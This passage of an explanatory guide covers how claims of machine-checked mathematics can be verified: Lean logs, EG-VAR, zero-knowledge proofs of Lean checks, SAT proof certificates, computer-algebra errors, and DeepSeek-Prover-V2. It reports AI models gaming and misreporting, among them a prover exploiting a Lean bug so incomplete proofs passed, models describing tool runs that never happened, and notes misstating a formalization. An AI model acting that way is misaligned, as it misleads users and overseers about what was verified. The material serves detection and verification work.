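| Lean version | 4.29.0 | "It passes in the version you use", when the run used an older one with a known bug |
| Library versions | Mathlib commit `5f2c…81d3` | "It uses the standard definitions", when somebody had edited the local copy of Mathlib |
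| Exact command | `lake env lean Easy.lean` | "I built the whole project", when Lean checked one file |
| Exit code | 0 | "It compiled", when Lean stopped with an error |
| Full output | `'easy' does not depend on any axioms` | "The proof has no gaps", when Lean reported `sorryAx` |
| Start time and duration | 5 October 2026, 14:02:11 UTC; 6.4 s | "I checked it again after the last change", when the run came earlier |
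| Signature | `a7d0…44be` | "This is the original record", when somebody changed a field afterwards |

A log must include both the exit code and the complete output. A `sorry` causes a warning but leaves the exit code at 0, so the gap in the proof shows up only in the output. A model or program that keeps just the last few lines may cut off the warning.

The record is reliable only if the author of the file is honest. A malicious file could print a false message while Lean compiles it or, if its code can read the signing key, steal the key. For a proof from an untrusted source, the logged command should run an independent checker on the exported proof, and the key should be kept on another machine.

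The version fields help rule out false claims and also make the run repeatable. Mathlib's contributors regularly rename theorems and change definitions, so an older correct proof may no longer compile. Without the versions, a user whose own run fails can't tell whether the model's claim was false or the library changed. A Lean project normally fixes the Lean version in `lean-toolchain` and the exact revision of every library in `lake-manifest.json`. With these files and the source, another machine should produce the same result. Lean's usual limit on how long a proof may take counts units of work, not seconds, so a slower computer rarely changes the result.

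*Verifying leangoppa* (Bernstein, 2023) gives a short list of commands that install Lean on a fresh virtual machine, download the compiled libraries in about a minute, and check Bernstein's dated archive of Lean proofs about error-correcting codes in a few more minutes. Bernstein also suggests disabling a line of a proof and running the check again to see what a failure looks like. This is worth doing with any verification command, because a command that checks nothing also reports no errors. However, his commands fetch the installer from its current development branch, so the installer can change from day to day.

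### Tying the claim to the record

A log helps only if someone compares it with the model's output. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) proposes EG-VAR, a system that automates this comparison for questions about tables of data. It labels an answer VERIFIED only if a proof checked by Lean shows that the answer follows from results a tool actually returned.

For a question such as "How many hurricanes occurred in the month of September?", a language model writes a formal statement with a gap for the answer. A model then requests tool calls, such as a count of the matching rows. The surrounding software runs each call and writes the result into a Lean file as an axiom. Other axioms, which Ren calls lifts, state what the table means, for example that the "name" column identifies what each row is about. The model proposes an answer and a proof, and the kernel checks the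 proof. A separate script then reads the output of `#print axioms` and allows only four kinds of axiom: EG-VAR's fixed definitions, Lean's three standard axioms, recorded tool results and approved lifts. The model cannot add an axiom of its own. If the model finds no acceptable proof, the system abstains.

Ren tested EG-VAR on 120 questions about tables from TableBench. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, EG-VAR answered all 120 correctly. The same model answered 114 correctly with the same tools but without Lean, and 107 without any tools. However, EG-VAR received a correct formal statement of every question, prepared in advance, while the other versions had only the question in words. Part of the advantage may therefore come from these statements rather than from the rule about evidence.

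A second test is more relevant to false reports. Ren changed figures in the tables to contradict common knowledge. In one table, Egypt had a population of 12 and Yemen about 25 million. Sonnet looked up both numbers correctly but still answered that Egypt was larger. Its log would have shown two genuine lookups and an answer that contradicted them. On 20 comparison questions with extreme changes, Sonnet with tools followed the table 16 times and EG-VAR all 20 times. Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, also followed the table all 20 times when it had tools, so EG-VAR made no difference for that model.

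When a model also had to write the formal statements, as it would in practice, Sonnet answered 84.2% of the 120 questions correctly, compared with 95% when it had tools but no Lean. Some of the drop came from abstentions and abandoned proofs, which don't mislead anyone. But in 3.3% of cases (1.7% with Claude Opus), EG-VAR labelled an answer VERIFIED after the model had formalized the question wrongly. For the hurricane question, the model asked for rows whose month was exactly "September", although many rows also included a year. The resulting proof was valid, but the count was 9 instead of 19.

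Ren acknowledges that the tools and lifts are trusted, so a wrong lift can certify a false answer. Someone has to review them, and a single table of country populations needed 63. Every test used a single table, with no conflicting sources. The guarantee also assumes the surrounding software is honest. Anyone can repeat the Lean check from the published file, the pinned versions and the log of tool calls, but this confirms only that the answer follows from the recorded results. The bundle has no signature, and an operator could write invented results into it. Ren suggests EG-VAR could run inside secure hardware, which can sign a statement of which program it ran.

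One worked example also seems to conflict with the system's own rules. Its proof finishes the arithmetic with `native_decide`, which adds an axiom that is not on the list of allowed axioms given in the paper.

The principle is still useful in mathematics. An assistant built this way could display "checked in Lean" only when its software had recorded a successful run on that exact statement, regardless of what the model wrote. This would keep the label off invented runs and many misreported results.

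### Proving that the checker ran

All the evidence so far depends on trusting the machine or organisation that made the record. A zero-knowledge proof removes much of this dependence, because it is data that lets others check that a computation gave a certain result without seeing the secret input. A zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, produces such proofs for ordinary programs. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes a program that adds two private numbers. The proof shows that the program ran and that the output was 5, but a reader can't tell whether the inputs were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

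*microLean and macroLean* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an MIT project, applied this to Lean. In macroLean, the zkVM, SP1, runs the independent checker nanoda on an export of the Lean proof, which is the secret input. SP1 produces evidence that every step of the run followed nanoda's code. A further stage compresses this evidence to about 4 kilobytes and hides the Lean proof.

Whoever verifies the result learns which program ran, because a verifying key identifies it. They also see a hash of the input, a value that represents the theorem's statement, and the number of declarations in the export. The proof itself stays secret, though Wang and colleagues slightly overstate this when they write that an adversary learns nothing about it. The number of declarations roughly indicates the proof's size, and someone who guessed the exact input could confirm the guess by hashing it.

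The public values do not include a list of axioms, so a verifier would have to read the checking program and its fixed settings to learn which axioms it permits. The verifier also needs to know that the definitions behind the statement are the usual ones, but Wang and colleagues describe the public value only as a representation of the theorem's statement.

They measured the cost on three very small theorems.

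| Theorem | Lean's own check | Evidence without secrecy | Zero-knowledge proof | Verifying the zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple negation implies single negation | 1.2 ms | 11.9 s | 909 s | 292 ms |
| n + 0 = 0 + n | 2.3 ms | 104.7 s | 1,144 s | 274 ms |
| n + m = m + n | 2.6 ms | 120.3 s | 957 s | 276 ms |

Producing a zero-knowledge proof of facts that Lean checks in a few thousandths of a second took between 15 and 19 minutes, and verifying that proof took at least 100 times as long as running Lean. Most of the production time went to the final stage, which takes a fixed amount of time. The first stage takes longer for larger Lean proofs, and took roughly 10,000 to 46,000 times as long as Lean's own check. If those ratios held for larger proofs, a proof that Lean checks in one minute would need between a week and a month. Three tiny examples are too few to show whether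 they would hold. Faster hardware would help, but there is little reason to use the version without secrecy, since its evidence takes up several megabytes while the Lean proofs themselves take up at most 61 kilobytes.

An earlier system, zkPi, by Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh of Stanford, had already produced zero-knowledge proofs for Lean theorems. The zkPi paper appeared at a leading security conference in 2024 and won the US National Security Agency's annual prize for the best scientific cybersecurity paper, according to SoS-VO's *2025 Best Scientific Cybersecurity Paper Competition Winner*. Its designers built the checker by hand as a system of equations and left out parts of Lean's logic, including quotient types, the subject of `Quot.sound`, one of the three standard axioms. macroLean reuses an existing checker and so covers all of Lean. The MIT group's other prototype, microLean,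 also uses a small checker written for the purpose. It was faster on the three theorems but cannot handle ordinary Lean proofs, and the group could not use it to produce a zero-knowledge proof that √2 is irrational. Wang and colleagues suggest removing quotient types from macroLean to save time, which would give it one of zkPi's gaps.

In 2026 Google announced a more efficient quantum circuit for breaking the cryptography that protects many cryptocurrencies. It kept the circuit secret and used a zero-knowledge proof to support the claim. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that the proof let others verify the claim without a "roadmap for bad actors". Google's program tested the secret circuit on 9,024 random inputs and confirmed that the circuit's size stayed within stated limits.

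Two weeks later Trail of Bits, a security company, produced a proof that it had an even better circuit, which did not exist. The proof passed Google's verification and had the same verifying key as the genuine proofs. The cryptography worked correctly, but Google's checking program accepted badly formed input and failed to enforce a rule that every quantum circuit must obey. Google fixed the program, and its scientific claims were unaffected. macroLean's designers acknowledge that it has the same weakness. If nanoda had a soundness bug, macroLean could produce a valid proof that nanoda had accepted a false theorem. The designers also removed nanoda's parser and moved parsing outside the zkVM, so the program they run is slightly different from the one other Lean users have tested.

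### When a log is worth having

A published proof doesn't need logs, signed receipts or cryptographic evidence that Lean ran, because anyone can run Lean on the file again. The recorded version numbers are still valuable for setting up the new run. If its result differs from the reported one, the old record can also help find the reason.

There is a fair argument for showing signed receipts in ordinary chat, because most users may never run Lean and so may get no better evidence. Receipts would expose most invented runs there with little effort. But if the proof is available, one competent person can check it for everyone else, and should do so before anyone relies on the result.

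A company may withhold a proof because it reveals how its software works, which leaves outsiders with nothing to re-check. Their only evidence is then a receipt from a neutral party, or a zero-knowledge proof if the theorem is small enough. An ordinary log may reveal too much. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) warns that logs of receipts can also retain sensitive content, and recommends that they hold as little data as possible.

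Failed searches are harder to verify. A claim such as "I tried every number up to a billion and found no counterexample" leaves nothing for a user to inspect unless the program also writes a certificate. The log has to cover the entire search. Claims about how often a system succeeds also need a complete log, because a model that needed 50 attempts to prove a theorem could show only the genuine receipt from the successful one.

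Running time depends on the particular run and machine, so nobody can confirm it by repeating the computation elsewhere. A claim that a model found a proof in ten minutes therefore needs signed start and end times from a clock that the model doesn't control.

Some computations, like Lam's search for a projective plane of order 10, take too much computer time to repeat in full, but a good log makes it possible to check part of the work. Suppose the operator splits a computation into 10,000 pieces and publishes the hash of each result before a sceptic picks 300 at random to repeat. If 1% of the results are false, the sceptic has about a 95% chance of finding one. If only one result is false, the chance is 3%. Sampling is therefore likely to catch an operator who skipped much of the work, but it will probably miss a single error, which may be enough to invalidate a mathematical claim.

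### Reasoning, receipts and the statement

A model generates its written reasoning in the same way as its answer, so the reasoning can list tool calls in order, like a log, even if no tool ran. Qwen3's imaginary stock-price tool showed this. A company's signature on the reasoning shows only that the model produced the text, and would be just as valid on a false account of a run.

One of Ren's cases shows how such an account can differ from what a model did. The question was about the average prominence of mountains above a certain height in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The model wrote in its notes that it had restricted the table to that country, but the formal statement it wrote in the same step had no such restriction. Someone reading the notes would have thought the statement was correct, because the mistake was visible only in the statement.

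No receipt would have caught that mistake either. *Actions with Receipts* reports the integrity of a record separately from whether the evidence in it supports the claim, and Lean checks need to be reported the same way. In another of Ren's tests, the model was asked for the average market value of the top five oil and gas companies. It dropped "top five" and formalized the average for the whole industry, which gave 241.6 billion instead of the correct 276.06 billion. The tool ran, the kernel accepted the proof, and a signed record of the run would have been accurate in every field. Somebody had to compare the formal statement with the question to find the error.

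## Solver and computer algebra results that carry their own evidence

In 2016 three computer scientists used a solver to settle an open problem about whole numbers. The solver produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes as a certificate for its answer.

### The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem

A Pythagorean triple consists of three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for settling whether anyone can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) showed that this is already impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825, although it is possible for the numbers up to 7,824.

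The two halves of this claim need different kinds of evidence. Given a colouring of the first 7,824 numbers, a program can check in a second that it works for every triple. For 7,825 no colouring works, so a proof has to rule out every possible colouring, and the number of colourings has more than 2,300 digits.

Heule and colleagues turned the question into a formula for a SAT solver. The formula has a variable for each number, which is true if the number is red and false if it is blue. The formula is made up of clauses, each listing alternatives, at least one of which must hold. Each triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, gives two clauses. One requires at least one of the three numbers to be red, and the other requires at least one to be blue. The numbers up to 7,825 contain 9,472 triples, so the formula has 18,944 clauses. Any assignment that satisfies them all is a valid colouring.

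One program split the problem into a million subproblems, called cubes, each fixing the colours of between 12 and 49 numbers. Further splitting and solving took about 35,000 processor hours, or two days on 800 cores. Every subproblem was unsatisfiable.

If a bug makes a solver skip a case that has a solution, the solver can still return "unsatisfiable". When Heule and colleagues used the limit 7,824, only one of the million subproblems had a solution, so a fault in that subproblem alone would have led them to announce, wrongly, that 7,824 was impossible. They therefore wanted a "durable proof", not just a report that they had run a solver.

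They had the solver write a proof for every subproblem and checked them all with a separate program. Another proof established that the million cubes covered every case. Even compressed, the proofs took up 14 terabytes, too much to share, so the team published a 68-gigabyte file that records how they split the problem. With this file, anyone could regenerate the proofs in about 13,000 processor hours and check them in another 16,000. Such evidence has to be maintained, though. Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, reports that the project's page was still online in August 2026 but its link to the 68-gigabyte archive was dead.

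### How a checker reads a solver's proof

A solver's proof of unsatisfiability is a list of new clauses, each justified by the clauses before it. The list ends with the empty clause, which offers no alternatives and so cannot hold. Four clauses are enough for a complete example:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The solver's first new clause is "x". To test it, the checker assumes that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 false. So x must be true, and the checker adds this as clause 5. The solver's next clause is the empty one. Since x is true, clause 3 forces y to be true, which makes clause 4 false. The checker reached this contradiction without assuming anything, so the four original clauses cannot all be true.

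In this test, called reverse unit propagation, the checker assumes that every alternative in the new clause is false, then repeatedly looks for a clause with only one alternative left and takes that alternative as true. If some clause has no alternatives left, the new clause is justified.

In the solvers' file formats, 1 stands for x, 2 for y, a minus sign for "not", and 0 ends a list. The same proof looks like this in the two main formats, DRAT and LRAT:

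```
DRAT        LRAT
1 0         5 1 0 1 2 0
0           6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The DRAT file contains only the new clauses, so the checker has to search for the older clauses that justify them. In a large proof, a single step may require thousands of propagations. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016) introduced LRAT to remove this search. The first LRAT line here gives the new clause's number, 5, then the clause itself, and then the hints 1 and 2, which are the numbers of the clauses the checker has to use, in order.

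Both formats also let the solver delete clauses it no longer needs, which saves memory, and add some clauses that do not follow from the earlier ones. For example, Heule and colleagues fixed the colour of the number 2,520 in advance. The formula does not imply that colour, but swapping red and blue in any valid colouring gives another valid colouring, so fixing it does not change whether a valid colouring exists.

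The rule for such steps is RAT (resolution asymmetric tautology). The solver picks one alternative in the new clause, say x. For every existing clause that contains "not x", the checker adds that clause's other alternatives to the new clause and confirms by unit propagation that the result follows from the formula.

This is safe because the formula still has a solution if it had one before. If an assignment satisfies all the old clauses but not the new one, changing x from false to true satisfies the new clause. The only clauses this change could make false are those that contain "not x". Each of those has another true alternative, because the joined clause was true before the change and none of its true alternatives came from the new clause. For example, if "x or y" is the only clause, a solver may add "x", although y alone would have satisfied the formula. Swapping two colours takes more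 steps, and Heule and colleagues describe it as tricky to express in DRAT.

### Checkers with their own proofs of correctness

A complete checker for such proofs can fit in 25 lines of Python, as Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2016) show in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*. Their checker reads GRIT, a forerunner of LRAT that has hints but no RAT steps. They also wrote a version in Coq (now Rocq), proved that it accepts a proof only if the formula is unsatisfiable, and used Coq to translate it into an ordinary program.

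Researchers call this a formally verified checker. Its correctness theorem covers every possible proof file, so neither the solver nor any tool that processes its output needs to be reliable. This is why LRAT could use an unverified program to add the hints. That program might even turn an incorrect proof into a correct one, but this does no harm because the verified checker checks the result against the original formula.

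Hints also make checking fast. On 280 competition problems, a C program that used them finished in 14 minutes, while the standard DRAT checker, drat-trim, took more than a day. The 14 minutes exclude the time a modified drat-trim needed to work out the hints. Newer solvers such as CaDiCaL write LRAT themselves, and *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) notes that checking is now faster than solving.

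For the Pythagorean triples, the Coq team regenerated 175 terabytes of proofs, which grew to 389 terabytes with the hints. Their verified checker accepted all of them after 2,608 processor days, using no more than 67 megabytes of memory at a time. A checker of this kind proves only that a particular formula has no solution, so the result holds, as the team noted, only if the formula correctly represents the problem.

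Heule and colleagues generated the formula with 19 lines of C, which a person can read. If the program had left out a triple, the formula would have had fewer requirements, and its unsatisfiability would still prove the theorem. But a clause about three numbers that are not a Pythagorean triple could invalidate the proof. A sceptic therefore needs to confirm only that every clause belongs to a real triple, not that the list is complete.

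The Coq team later also removed the need for this reading. Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp, in *Formally Verifying the Solution to the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem*, stated the original problem in Coq, generated the formula there, and proved that a colouring of all the numbers would satisfy it. They also proved that the simplifications and the division into cubes were sound. They found no flaw in the 2016 work. The result still requires some trust, because the million checks ran outside Coq, in a translated program with a small handwritten interface.

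Szeider's tool, lrat-catcher, also produces a Lean theorem that other proofs can use. Lean reads the LRAT certificate while the solver is still writing it, so nobody has to store it. One of Szeider's theorems states that any 18 people include four who all know each other or four who are all strangers, and that 17 people are not enough. He wrote the encoding in Lean too and proved it correct, so a reader only has to understand the final statement.

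Lean runs these checks through `native_decide`, so besides the three standard axioms, the theorem about 18 people depends on 1,027 others, one for each compiled calculation. Szeider tested the tool by corrupting certificates and saved states in 13 ways, and Lean rejected all of them.

He also had Lean check 174 terabytes of certificates for a theorem about hexagons, and every certificate passed. But he does not claim the theorem, because an earlier version of lrat-catcher had recorded the separate runs as axioms about the same input stream. These axioms cannot all be true, so anything could be proved from them. Correcting this would mean solving the whole problem again.

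SMT solvers have no proof format as widely shared as DRAT, partly because numbers, arrays and other kinds of object each need their own rules of reasoning. Lean users can avoid part of this difficulty with the tactic `bv_decide`, which reduces questions about fixed-length binary numbers to SAT, runs a solver and checks its LRAT certificate. This check again relies on compiled code, which adds an axiom to the proof. Another tool, lean-smt, evaluates in the kernel, so it doesn't add that axiom.

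An AI model that uses a SAT solver can return the formula, the program that generated it and the proof file. If the model also wrote the encoding, that is the part most worth checking.

### Certifying algorithms

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2011) defines a certifying algorithm as one that produces, with each output, an easily checked certificate, or witness, that no bug has corrupted that output. A SAT proof is one such witness. The user gives the input, output and witness to a checker, which accepts or rejects them.

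Mehlhorn's slides, also titled *Certifying Algorithms*, list three requirements for a good witness. A valid witness must exist exactly when the answer is right, it must be easy to understand why the witness proves the answer, and checking it must be trivial. For example, a program that decides whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines can return such a drawing as its witness. Mehlhorn says that in 1995 he and Stefan Näher were the first to build a large software library, LEDA, on the principle of returning a witness with each answer. Beyer (2025), in *Certifying Software Verification*, applies this principle to programs that analyse other programs.

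Many everyday results from a computer algebra system have witnesses that a person can check by hand. Suppose a model reports that the greatest common divisor of 240 and 46 is 2. It is easy to see that 2 divides both numbers, since 240 = 2 · 120 and 46 = 2 · 23. To show that no larger number does, the model can add one equation:

47 · 46 − 9 · 240 = 2162 − 2160 = 2

Any number that divides both 46 and 240 also divides 47 × 46 − 9 × 240, which equals 2, so their greatest common divisor is at most 2. The extended version of Euclid's algorithm finds the coefficients 47 and −9 along with the greatest common divisor, and Mehlhorn lists it among the early examples of algorithms that return evidence with their answers. The reader can check the equation without knowing the algorithm.

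A claim that a number is prime seems to call for a search through possible divisors, but a Pratt certificate avoids this. For 71, the certificate consists of the number 7 and the factorisation 70 = 2 · 5 · 7. The reader raises 7 to certain powers and keeps only the remainder after division by 71:

| Power | Remainder after division by 71 | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| 7^5 | 51 | 16,807 = 236 · 71 + 51 |
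| 7^7 | 14 | 51 · 49 = 2,499 |
| 7^10 | 45 | 51 · 51 = 2,601 |
| 7^14 | 54 | 14 · 14 = 196 |
| 7^35 | 70 | 45 · 45 · 45 · 51 = 4,647,375 |
| 7^70 | 1 | 70 · 70 = 4,900 |

Since 7^70 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 71, the smallest positive exponent that gives remainder 1 must divide 70. If that exponent were less than 70, it would divide 35, 14 or 10 (70 divided by each of its prime factors), and 7 raised to that number would also leave remainder 1. None of 7^35, 7^14 and 7^10 does, so the smallest exponent is 70. The first 70 powers of 7 therefore leave 70 different remainders, none of which shares a factor greater than 1 with 71. These must be all the numbers from 1 to 70, so 71 is prime.

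This argument assumes that 2, 5 and 7 are prime. If somebody passed off 70 = 7 · 10 as a prime factorisation, the reader would test only the exponents 10 and 7 and could overlook a smallest exponent of 14. The certificate therefore covers the factors in the same way:

- For 7, the witness is 3. After division by 7, 3^6 leaves 1, while 3^3 leaves 6 and 3^2 leaves 2.
- For 5, the witness is 2. After division by 5, 2^4 leaves 1 and 2^2 leaves 4.
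- For 3, which is a factor of 6, the witness is also 2, because 2^2 leaves 1 after division by 3 and 2^1 leaves 2.
- The number 2 needs no certificate.

No certificate could have passed this test for the composite number that o3 presented as a prime. But producing a certificate for a prime of that size can be hard, because it requires factorising the number one less than the prime. For large primes, programs often use certificates based on elliptic curves instead.

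A reader can check a claimed antiderivative by differentiating it, without needing a separate certificate. For example, if a system claims that (x − 1)e^x is an antiderivative of xe^x, the product rule gives e^x + (x − 1)e^x = xe^x, which confirms the claim. This check is much simpler than the original computation because differentiation follows fixed rules, while integration can require long searches.

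Checking an antiderivative by differentiating it is valid only where the formula and its derivative exist. The derivative of −1/x is 1/x², but using −1/x to find the area under 1/x² from −1 to 1 gives −2, although 1/x² is always positive. The formula is undefined at 0, and the true area is infinite.

A formula for an antiderivative can also jump where the original function is smooth. For example, the derivative of (2/√3) · arctan(tan(x/2)/√3) is 1/(2 + cos x), but the formula jumps at x = π. Subtracting its value at 0 from its value at 2π gives an area of 0, but the true area is about 3.63. A reader who wants a definite integral should look for jumps between the endpoints or also estimate the area numerically.

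### Wrong determinants from a genuine run

Computer algebra systems sometimes make mistakes, even on whole numbers, where rounding cannot be the cause. In *Misfortunes of a mathematicians' trio using Computer Algebra Systems* (2013, printed in the American Mathematical Society's *Notices* in 2014), Durán, Pérez and Varona describe how Mathematica gave them wrong determinants. A determinant is a number calculated from a square table of numbers, called a matrix.

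The three mathematicians were looking for counterexamples to their own conjectures, and one of them found some apparent ones with Mathematica. Another checked them in Maple, a competing system, and found that they were not counterexamples. The disagreement could have come from their own code, so they rewrote it from scratch. Mathematica then produced apparent counterexamples to a theorem that Samuel Karlin and Gábor Szegő had proved in 1961, and gave different results for the same input.

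To isolate the fault, they built 14-by-14 matrices of very large whole numbers and computed the same determinant twice. In one example, Mathematica returned about −3.3 · 10^9768 and then about −8.2 · 10^9768. Maple and the free system SageMath both gave about 1.95 · 10^9762, so both of Mathematica's answers had the wrong sign and were more than a million times too large. The error affected version 8, released in 2010, through 9.0.1, then the current version. Wolfram Research, which makes Mathematica, acknowledged that it looked like "a serious mistake".

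An AI model that passed on the first determinant would have reported its tool's output honestly and still misled the user.

Durán and colleagues complained that commercial systems hide their algorithms and their lists of known bugs. SageMath's code is public, but it has had errors too. *Beyond the black box* (Demeyer, Stein and Whitcher, 2016) describes how SageMath 5.6 stalled on determinants of matrices larger than 50 by 50, the size at which it switched to another algorithm. Users could read the code to find out why it stalled.

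Mathematica has had problems beyond determinants. *Comparative Verification of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions* (2022) compared computer algebra systems with a standard online collection of formulas and found that Mathematica had trouble with integrals and behaved confusingly with rational numbers. The developers confirmed some of these problems as bugs, while others came from the researchers' own testing method.

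### Results without a short certificate

Some claims leave the reader with little or nothing to check directly:

| Claim | What the reader can check quickly | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "I searched up to a billion and found no counterexample" | Nothing | Whether the search missed or misjudged a case |
| "There are exactly 43 solutions" | Each solution on the list | Whether the list is complete |
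| "This is the shortest round trip through 60 cities" | The route and its length | Whether a shorter route exists |
| "The average over a million simulations is 0.37" | Nothing | Whether the simulations ran, and ran correctly |
| "This integral has no elementary formula" | Nothing | Whether the program applied the theory correctly |

Mehlhorn states in his slides that every deterministic program has a certifying counterpart, but that Monte Carlo algorithms, which use random choices and may give a wrong answer, have none. The first claim doesn't guarantee a short witness, and the triples proof shows how long one can be.

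If a finite search can be expressed as a SAT formula, a solver can supply the missing certificate. For years, a standard encyclopedia of integer sequences gave 43 as the number of essentially different ways to cover a 16-by-16 chessboard with as few queens as possible. In 2025 Rostami and Bright used a SAT solver to correct this to 371, and Szeider has since confirmed their count with a theorem in Lean. A list of 44 different arrangements would have refuted the old number, but confirming the new one required a proof that there was no 372nd.

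If a result has no certificate, the simplest check is to run the program again. This exposes invented results and some intermittent errors, such as Mathematica giving different determinants for the same matrix, but a program with a consistent bug will repeat the same wrong answer. It therefore also helps to test a search program on a case known to have a solution. For example, if a solver can't find a colouring for 7,824, its failure to find one for 7,825 is not good evidence that none exists.

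Checking a result with a second system gives stronger evidence if the two systems are independent. SageMath passes much of its symbolic integration to another program, Maxima, so agreement between those two may be a single result reported twice. An AI model that writes both programs may also make the same mistake in each. The second program should use a different method and ideally have a different author.

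Some results that take a long computation to reproduce can be spot-checked quickly. For a huge determinant, the reader can pick a random nine-digit prime, replace every entry in the matrix with its remainder after division by that prime, and calculate the determinant of the new matrix, keeping only remainders throughout so the numbers stay small. The result must match the remainder of the claimed determinant. A wrong answer passes only if the prime divides the difference between the claimed and true determinants. In the published example, that difference has fewer than 9,770 digits, so at most about 1,200 of the roughly 45 million nine-digit primes can divide it, and a single test would miss the error less than once in 36,000 attempts.

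That check works well because a wrong determinant gives a wrong remainder for almost every prime, whereas rerunning random parts of a long search will usually miss a single error.

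## DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and proofs that compiled with a gap

At the end of April 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained to write Lean proofs. It came in two sizes, 671 billion and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reported that the larger model solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a set of North American university competition problems translated into Lean. The earlier provers in the paper's comparison solved at most eight.

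Under the heading "Skill Discovery", the DeepSeek-Prover-V2 paper reported that the small model had, surprisingly, solved 13 problems that the large one had not, raising the total to 62. It often did so using one unusual family of lemmas. Two of these proofs are printed in an appendix.

The next day Wang Jingting, who had been trying out the small model, pointed out on the Lean community's chat forum that neither printed proof seemed to prove anything (*DeepSeek-Prover V2*, Jiang and others, 2025). Both relied on `apply?`, a tactic that searches for useful lemmas, and the rest of each proof was trivial. Other users soon confirmed that both proofs were incomplete.

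### Three false proofs and the corrected counts

The two printed proofs were for problem A4 of the 2005 Putnam competition and problem B4 of 2007. Pietro Monticone found a third false proof among the solutions that DeepSeek had published for MiniF2F, a benchmark of 488 mostly school-level problems. The problem is to prove that n non-negative numbers whose product is 1 have a sum of at least n. The model stated a general inequality between the average of some numbers and their product, and left its proof to the search tactic `apply?`. The search could not have succeeded, because the inequality is false as written. It fails for an empty list, whose average is 0 because Lean defines division by zero as 0, but whose product is 1.

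Lean users then checked the other published solutions, and Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, checked the 49 proofs that DeepSeek sent him.

| Result | Announced | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F, test half | 217 of 244 | Unchanged |
| MiniF2F, validation half | 222 of 244 | One fewer |
| PutnamBench, large model | 49 of 658 | 47 of 657 |
| PutnamBench, both models | 62 of 658 | DeepSeek acknowledged that several of the small model's proofs were false |

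The large model's PutnamBench count fell from 49 to 47 after Tsoukalas corrected two formal statements that were much easier than the original problems. False proofs did not cause the drop, since all 49 had passed SafeVerify, a tool that compares a submitted proof with the required theorem. *Goedel-Prover-V2* later used the corrected figure, citing 47 as the record that its own model beat with 86.

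The early alarm was therefore partly exaggerated. InfoQ (2025) quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research institute Epoch AI, relaying a suggestion that the PutnamBench proofs were "nonsense". This was true of the two proofs in the appendix but not of the 49 behind the main claim.

DeepSeek did not answer in the forum discussion. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous version and left during work on V2, said that the earlier checking script relied on Lean's warning messages and that V2 probably used the same method. DeepSeek revised its paper in the summer of 2025. As users in the *DeepSeek-Prover V2* discussion noted, DeepSeek acknowledged in the new version that the small model had exploited a bug to pass several PutnamBench problems, and stated that the large model's outputs did not show this behaviour. DeepSeek also removed the false MiniF2F proof from its published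 solutions.

GasStationManager, the pseudonymous developer of SafeVerify, suspected that the large model had produced that MiniF2F proof, which would contradict DeepSeek's statement. The original paper makes this less likely because it attributes nearly all the validation results to an earlier stage of training, in which another model split problems into steps and a 7-billion-parameter prover proved each step.

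### Why Lean printed no warning

`apply?` is meant for people still writing a proof. It searches the library for lemmas that fit the current goal and prints suggestions. If none of them finishes the proof, it fills the gap with the same kind of placeholder as `sorry`, and Lean should warn that the theorem uses `sorry`.

Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced why the warning was missing. Lean has a special form of the placeholder for places where it has already reported an error. Lean hides further messages involving this form, so that one mistake doesn't produce a long list of them. In Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, `apply?` inserted the special form without first reporting an error, so Lean hid the warning.

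This alone did not hide the gap, because a simple failed `apply?` still produced the warning. The false proofs also contained a second mistake, which made Lean stop processing the theorem before it reached the usual `sorry` warning. Lean also hid the error message for that mistake because of the placeholder. The file therefore compiled even though Lean had not proved the theorem or added it to the environment, its record of accepted definitions and theorems.

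Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, called this a bad bug in the user interface but not a soundness bug. Lean had never added the theorem, so the kernel had not accepted anything false, and any later proof that relied on it would have failed.

Lean 4.13.0, released before DeepSeek published its results, had already fixed this case. It continues past the second mistake, adds the theorem and prints the warning. Zhu then found a related case that newer versions still accepted silently, and Lean's developers fixed it within days for version 4.20.0.

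### Checks that start from the required theorem

Users tried the false proofs, or small examples of the same defect, on the usual checking tools. In Lean 4.9.0 they got these results:

| Check | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's editor | Messages about the file | No errors or warnings |
| `lake build` | Whether the project compiles | Success, even when set to fail on warnings |
| lean4checker | Theorems stored in the compiled file | Success |
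| `#print axioms` | The theorem named in the command | Error: unknown constant |
| SafeVerify | The required theorem and its statement | Error: theorem not found in submission |

The editor and the build showed no problems because Lean had hidden the messages they depend on. lean4checker rechecks the theorems in a compiled file with the kernel and doesn't use those messages. It passed this file because the false theorem wasn't in it.

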